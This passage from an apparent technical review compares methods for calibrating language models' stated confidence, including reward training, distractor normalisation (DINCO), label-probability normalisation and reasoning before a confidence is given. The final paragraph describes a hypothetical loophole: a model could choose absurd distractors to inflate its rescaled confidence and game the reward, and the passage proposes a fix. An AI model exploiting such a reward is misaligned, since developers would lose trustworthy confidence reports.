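| Reward method | Maths, calibration error | Maths, AUROC | General, calibration error | General, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
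| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

Every average improved, and accuracy rose by a little over one point. Practice without reinforcement learning cut the calibration error from 0.34 to 0.14 on mathematics and from 0.47 to 0.25 on general reasoning. But it also lowered AUROC on general reasoning from 0.66 to 0.61, so reinforcement learning was still needed to separate right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar tasks.

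These results support the view that a proper reward isn't enough when a model starts out using a narrow range of confidence levels, at least over a training run of this length. They don't show that the narrow range is permanent. The Llama model that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained also began by stating 8 or more out of 10 almost every time, but it came to use much more of the scale without preliminary practice. Its task may have been easier, because it chose from only eleven numbers and judged short factual answers. The models with the extra practice also had more training on graded answers, which could explain part of their advantage.

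Training also did harm on some tests. On DROP, a reading test where the model was already right more than 80% of the time, DCPO raised the calibration error from 0.02 to 0.14. It also raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.76, which means the model got better at ranking its answers by confidence. Wang and colleagues consider the original low error deceptive, because the model gave nearly the same confidence to right and wrong answers. But the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and ranking, worsened from −0.133 to −0.165, and it also worsened under the other four methods.

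### What a theorem about the best report leaves open

Even a model that reached the optimum might not be very informative. Damani and colleagues point out that a given answer is either right or wrong, so p has to mean its chance of being right given what a limited predictor can tell. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones satisfies the theorem by reporting its overall accuracy every time. On HotpotQA, where their trained model was right 62.1% of the time, that constant report would have earned a Brier score of about −0.235. The trained model earned −0.21 and the correctness-only copy earned −0.37, so a constant report could have produced most of the improvement in this score.

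The theorems also cover only the questions on which the model is rewarded in training. *ConfTuner* trained one version of Llama on HotpotQA and another on school mathematics, with the same strictly proper loss. The version trained on mathematics had a lower calibration error on mathematics (0.08 against 0.13) but a higher one on HotpotQA (0.23 against 0.04). A developer therefore can't conclude from a proof and a good result on trivia that a model's confidence reports will be calibrated on medical questions.

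A reward that scores one answer at a time doesn't directly enforce coherence between answers. A model's confidence in incompatible answers should sum to at most one, so a higher total proves that at least one report is too high, even if nobody knows the right answer. Damani and colleagues checked this by sampling several responses to each question and adding up the average confidence in each distinct answer. On HotpotQA, the totals for the model trained with the combined reward were close to one. On new tasks they often exceeded one, though by less than the totals for the copy rewarded only for correctness.

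## Tests of normalising a language model's confidence over rival answers

Damani and colleagues added up a model's confidence in incompatible answers to check the model's coherence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use such a total to correct the model's confidence. They ask a model for its confidence in its own answer and in several rivals, then divide the first figure by the total.

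### Why separate ratings can add up to more than one

A language model with little information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might report 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence that he was born in 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this effect suggestibility. When a model has little information about a subject, seeing a claim in the prompt raises its confidence in that claim. They point out that this need not be irrational, because being asked about 1980 is weak evidence for 1980. But a reader can't accept both reports, because he can't have been born in both years and the two figures add up to 120%.

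The model has to be asked about each rival answer separately. If it lists several guesses and their probabilities in one reply, it can make the probabilities sum to one by simple arithmetic, and the total is then no evidence of what it knows.

The correction assumes that suggestion multiplies the model's underlying confidence in every rival answer by the same factor. For example, if the underlying values for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the factor is 1.6, the model reports 0.8, 0.48 and 0.32. These sum to 1.6, and dividing each by 1.6 recovers the underlying values.

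Other kinds of bias would not cancel in this way. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) suggest that language models mix every probability judgement with the same prior. Suppose a model's underlying confidences in three answers were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and it reported 0.6 times each confidence plus 0.2. Its reports would be 0.5, 0.38 and 0.32. Dividing them by their sum, 1.2, gives 0.42, 0.32 and 0.27, which are coherent but more even than the underlying confidences.

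To test for suggestibility, Wang and Stengel-Eskin gave 1,000 TriviaQA questions to Qwen3-8B and had it judge ten candidate answers to each question separately. If the model's confidence reflected its lack of knowledge, its total confidence across the ten candidates should be lower on questions it answered wrongly. If its errors were firm misconceptions, the totals should be similar whether it answered rightly or wrongly. If it was suggestible, the totals should be higher on questions it answered wrongly.

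The mean and median totals were higher for wrong answers. Some wrong answers had totals near 0, so the model sometimes gave every candidate low confidence. GPT-4.1 showed the same tendency on the harder questions of SimpleQA. This is good evidence that a high total is a warning sign, but weaker evidence that suggestion causes high totals, because the experiment compared easy questions with hard ones and didn't vary what the prompt suggested.

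### How DINCO computes a confidence

Wang and Stengel-Eskin call their method DINCO, for distractor-normalised coherence. The model first answers the question, then generates distractors by beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step and extends them. This gives distinct, plausible answers, whereas repeated sampling would mostly return the same few. If a commercial model doesn't offer beam search, DINCO approximates it from the token probabilities or prompts the model for a list of candidates. For a claim in a longer text, DINCO prompts the model for a similar but false claim.

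The model then rates its own answer and each distractor in separate prompts. Some distractors may be paraphrases of each other or of the main answer, so a small separate model estimates whether each claim entails or contradicts the others. DINCO uses these estimates to give each distractor two weights:

- The uniqueness weight is 1 divided by the sum of the probabilities that the distractors on the list, including the distractor itself, entail it. Two paraphrases therefore get a weight of about one half each.
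- The contradiction weight is the average probability that the distractor contradicts the main answer and that the main answer contradicts it. A paraphrase of the main answer gets a weight near 0.

Write f₀ for the confidence in the main answer, fᵢ for the confidence in distractor i, and uᵢ and cᵢ for its two weights. The normaliser is

β = max(1, f₀ + Σ fᵢuᵢcᵢ),

and the normalised confidence is f₀/β. Because β is never below 1, this step can lower a confidence but never raise it.

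Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a TriviaQA question that asks what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*. Qwen3-8B answered "a gun". The last column below shows each rating multiplied by its weights.

| Candidate | Rating | Uniqueness | Contradiction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gun (main answer) | 1.00 | – | – | 1.00 |
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
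| A stash of drugs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A set of keys | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A jar of spiders | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A jar of honey | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

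The contributions sum to about 5.9, so normalising lowers the confidence in "a gun" from 1.00 to 0.17. The dataset's answer is "a machine gun", so "a gun" was nearly right, but the model assigned just as much confidence to a bomb and a stash of drugs.

Finally, DINCO averages the normalised confidence with self-consistency, the share of sampled answers that match the main one. The main answer counts as a sample, so if three of five extra samples were "a gun", the share would be 4/6, or 0.67. Averaging this with the normalised confidence of 0.17 would give a final confidence of 0.42.

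The two measures often rank different answers first. On the 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the answer that Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate was also the one it rated highest in only 592 cases.

One of Wang and Stengel-Eskin's examples casts doubt on the assumption of a common factor. Qwen3-8B rated the claim that the actress Kalki Koechlin played Chandni in *Chandni Chowk to China* at 0.07, but rated the same sentence with stray asterisks at 1.00. If two copies of the same claim don't share a factor, related claims can't all share one. The weights halved each copy's influence, but the one with asterisks still made up about a third of the total.

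### Effects on calibration

Wang and Stengel-Eskin use "verbalised confidence" for two things. In most of their tests, including the examples above, they ask the model whether an answer is correct and divide the token probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". They repeat some tests with a percentage that the model writes, which is verbalised confidence in the stricter sense. The table shows the results for written percentages on TriviaQA. The four middle columns give calibration errors, and the last two give averages over the four models.

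| Source of confidence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written percentage | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.31 | −0.30 | 0.75 |
| The same, normalised | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.27 | −0.22 | 0.82 |
| Self-consistency | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.30 | −0.24 | 0.77 |
| DINCO | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.18 | 0.83 |

Normalising alone improved calibration for all four models, but three of them remained poorly calibrated. It also raised the AUROC. The total confidence across rival answers differs between questions, so dividing by it can move a doubtful answer below a sound one. Dividing every confidence by the same number would not have changed the AUROC.

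Averaging with self-consistency usually helped further, but Qwen3-1.7B's calibration error rose from 0.07 with normalising alone to 0.17 with the full method.

Normalising can also correct too much. With yes-or-no token probabilities, normalising alone raised the calibration error of the larger Qwen3-32B from 0.15 to 0.19 and worsened its Brier score from −0.158 to −0.169. Since normalising never raises a confidence, the extra error must come from answers whose confidence became too low. The full method reduced the error to 0.07 and improved the Brier score to −0.131.

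On SimpleQA, DINCO reduced the calibration error of yes-or-no probabilities from 0.55 to 0.09 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.41 to 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results were weaker when the models wrote their confidence as percentages and simply listed the distractors. DINCO's calibration errors were then 0.16 and 0.08, lower than those of self-consistency (0.22 and 0.17), but it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.70 compared with 0.75 for self-consistency on both models. For GPT-4.1, the two methods had nearly the same Brier score, about −0.25.

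Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested single claims from biographies that the models had written about 183 people. With written percentages, DINCO reduced the calibration error from 0.33 to 0.05 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.48 to 0.12 for Gemma-3-4B. Normalising alone reduced Gemma's error slightly further, to 0.09. It reduced Qwen's error only to 0.18 and lowered its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.69.

The weights for duplicates were essential. Normalising Qwen3-8B's yes-or-no probabilities on TriviaQA gave a calibration error of 0.17 with the weights and 0.36 without them, compared with 0.24 with no normalisation. Leaving out the weights can only increase the total by which each rating is divided, so many answers must have received too little confidence. A developer who divides by the unweighted sum of the ratings may therefore make calibration worse.

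### Ten calls compared with a hundred

DINCO uses more computation than asking the model once, so Wang and Stengel-Eskin checked whether self-consistency could match it with more samples. They gave DINCO five distractors and five samples, and raised the number of samples for self-consistency from 10 to 100. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, the extra samples made almost no difference, and DINCO remained better calibrated.

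Comparing 10 calls with 100 slightly understates the computation DINCO uses, because the model has to rate each distractor as well as generate it. DINCO needed 32% more computation than self-consistency with 10 samples. But self-consistency with 100 samples needed 7.6 times as much as DINCO, so extra computation doesn't explain the result.

Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of how often the model produces an answer, but doesn't show whether the answer is right. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, self-consistency will approach 0.9 as more samples are drawn. Ratings of rival answers add different information, since the model may also accept several of the rivals.

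Taking more samples also can't provide many distinct levels of confidence when most answers are repeated. Self-consistency with 100 samples gives different confidences to the answers to two randomly chosen questions 83% of the time, compared with 99.8% for DINCO. Finer distinctions let a developer choose more precisely which answers to reject, but they are useful only if higher confidence goes with a higher chance of being right.

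### Raw and normalised label probabilities

Normalisation solves a different problem when the numbers are token probabilities for the labels of a multiple-choice question. These probabilities come from a single distribution over possible next tokens, so those for A, B, C and D can't sum to more than one, but they can sum to much less because the model may also assign probability to other tokens.

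*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compares raw and normalised label probabilities as part of a benchmark on scientific question answering. The benchmark mainly concerns long answers, but this comparison used only the token probability of the label. The models did not state their confidence in words or numbers.

With the chosen prompt, the answer labels received 24% of the probability on average in base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The share was 99% in instruction-tuned models and 70% in reasoning models. Suppose a base model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.12, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. Its raw confidence in A is 0.12. Normalising divides each probability by their total, 0.24, which gives 0.50, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08.

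Müller and colleagues found that the probability missing from the four labels mainly reflected how well the model understood that it should reply with a label. They had expected that a model might use raw probabilities to express general uncertainty, by giving less to all four labels. They report that normalising clearly improved calibration, and show plots for one base model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. In the example above, the missing 0.76 is the chance that the next token is not a label, rather than a belief that all four answers are wrong.

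For instruction-tuned models, the label probabilities already add up to about 0.99, so dividing by that total changes almost nothing. Many of these models put nearly all the probability on one label whether or not it was right. Normalising can't correct this, because a model that gives label A a probability of 0.97 out of a total of 0.99 still gives it 0.98 afterwards. The Mistral models were an exception.

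In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The instruction-tuned models' stated confidence showed no relation to accuracy, and some reasoning models did slightly better. Agreement among ten sampled responses was much better calibrated than stated confidence. This supports DINCO's use of self-consistency, but the experiment didn't test dividing confidence by a total.

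### Considering alternatives before stating a confidence

DINCO uses separate prompts to ask about rival answers, but a model may also consider rivals in its reasoning before it states a confidence. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested whether this makes the stated confidence more informative. They gave DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, 270 questions from five datasets and controlled how many tokens of reasoning it wrote before its answer and confidence. If it stopped reasoning too early, they added "Wait" and had it continue.

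Without reasoning, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to as much as 0.80, and accuracy rose from about 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

Reasoning also improved the answers, so its effect on confidence is clearer on the 126 questions that only required recalling a fact. With about 200 tokens of reasoning, accuracy on these questions barely changed, from 51% to 53%, but the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

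AUROC measures ranking, so this doesn't show that the confidence scores became calibrated. They averaged 80% on wrong answers, which suggests that they were still much too high.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty to read out and has to explore possible answers to form one. As evidence, they report that another model, shown only the reasoning, could reproduce very similar confidences. But the experiment varied the length of the reasoning, and longer reasoning may do more than bring up alternatives. The conclusion is also stronger than the evidence, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues' probes found information about uncertainty inside other models. Perhaps a model needs reasoning or training before it can use that information when it reports its confidence.

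### Missing and duplicated answers

Suppose a question has four candidate answers with true chances of 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and a 0.30 chance that none is right. A model reports exactly these chances when asked about each answer separately, so its reports need no correction. The table shows how dividing by the sum of the four reports changes its report on the first answer.

| Answers on the list | Sum of reports | Normalised report on the first |
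|---|---|---|
| The four answers | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The four and a paraphrase of the first | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| The four and "none of these" | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| The four, the paraphrase and "none of these" | 1.35 | 0.26 |

Normalising over the four answers leaves no probability for the chance that all of them are wrong, which raises the report from 0.35 to 0.50. Over many such questions, answers reported at 0.50 would be right only 35% of the time. Including the paraphrase means the first answer is counted twice, which lowers its report to 0.33. That is close to the true chance only because the two errors nearly cancel. With "none of these" on the list, only the error from the paraphrase remains, and the report falls to 0.26.

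DINCO would avoid both errors here. It would leave the first report at 0.35, because the four sum to less than 1, and give the paraphrase a contradiction weight near 0. But its lower limit of 1 on the divisor doesn't help once suggestion has inflated the reports. If the model doubles every report, the four become 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, which sum to 1.40, and the normalised report on the first is again 0.50. Adding "none of these" restores 0.35 only if the model doubles its report on that option too, to 0.60. It may not, since "none of these" suggests no particular answer.

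Even a perfect list doesn't help if the ratings don't distinguish between the answers. If the model rates all four answers and "none of these" at 0.9, normalising gives 0.20 for each, as it would if every rating were 0.3. These reports are frequency calibrated over the whole list because they match the overall share of truths, but they are uninformative because they are constant. But if the model always gives the first answer as its own, it will be right 35% of the time with a stated confidence of 20%.

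In one of Wang and Stengel-Eskin's examples, GPT-4.1 was asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. The candidates were the numbers from 1 to 10, and the model rated eight of them at 100% and the other two at 80%. Its own answer, 2, and the right answer, 3, both had a normalised confidence of 0.10. Normalising correctly removed the model's certainty in its wrong answer, but it couldn't identify the right one.

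Ratings can also be in the wrong proportions. Suppose the five options have true chances of 0.35, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.30, and the model rates them 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The ratings sum to 3, so the normalised reports are 0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. These sum to one, but they make the second option as likely as the first and give the last, "none of these", a third of its true chance. Normalising divides every rating by the same number, so it can't correct the ratios between them.

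Dividing each rating by the sum of the ratings guarantees coherence over the list, meaning that the reports sum to one. The reports also match the chances only if the list contains exactly one true option and the ratios between the ratings equal the ratios between the chances.

### Rescaling afterwards and scoring the rescaled report

DINCO rescales a model's confidence ratings after the model has produced them, so it doesn't train the model to give better ones. A developer could instead rescale the ratings during training and reward the model by the logarithm of the rescaled rating for the right answer. Earlier training experiments that rewarded confidence scored each rating as the model gave it, without rescaling.

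In the example with five options, this reward has an expected value of −1.43 if the rescaled reports equal the true chances, −1.61 if the ratings are all equal, and −1.63 for the ratings with the wrong proportions. The partition theorems imply that training would favour ratings with the right ratios but not any particular scale, so users would have to see the rescaled numbers.

The developer would also have to control the list of answers. If the model chose its own distractors and the reward was 0 whenever the right answer wasn't listed, the model could list only absurd rivals and rate them near 0. Its own answer would then have a rescaled confidence of almost 1. The reward would be almost 0 if that answer was right and exactly 0 if it was wrong, as under the truth-only log score. Including a scored "none of these" option on every list would remove this loophole.
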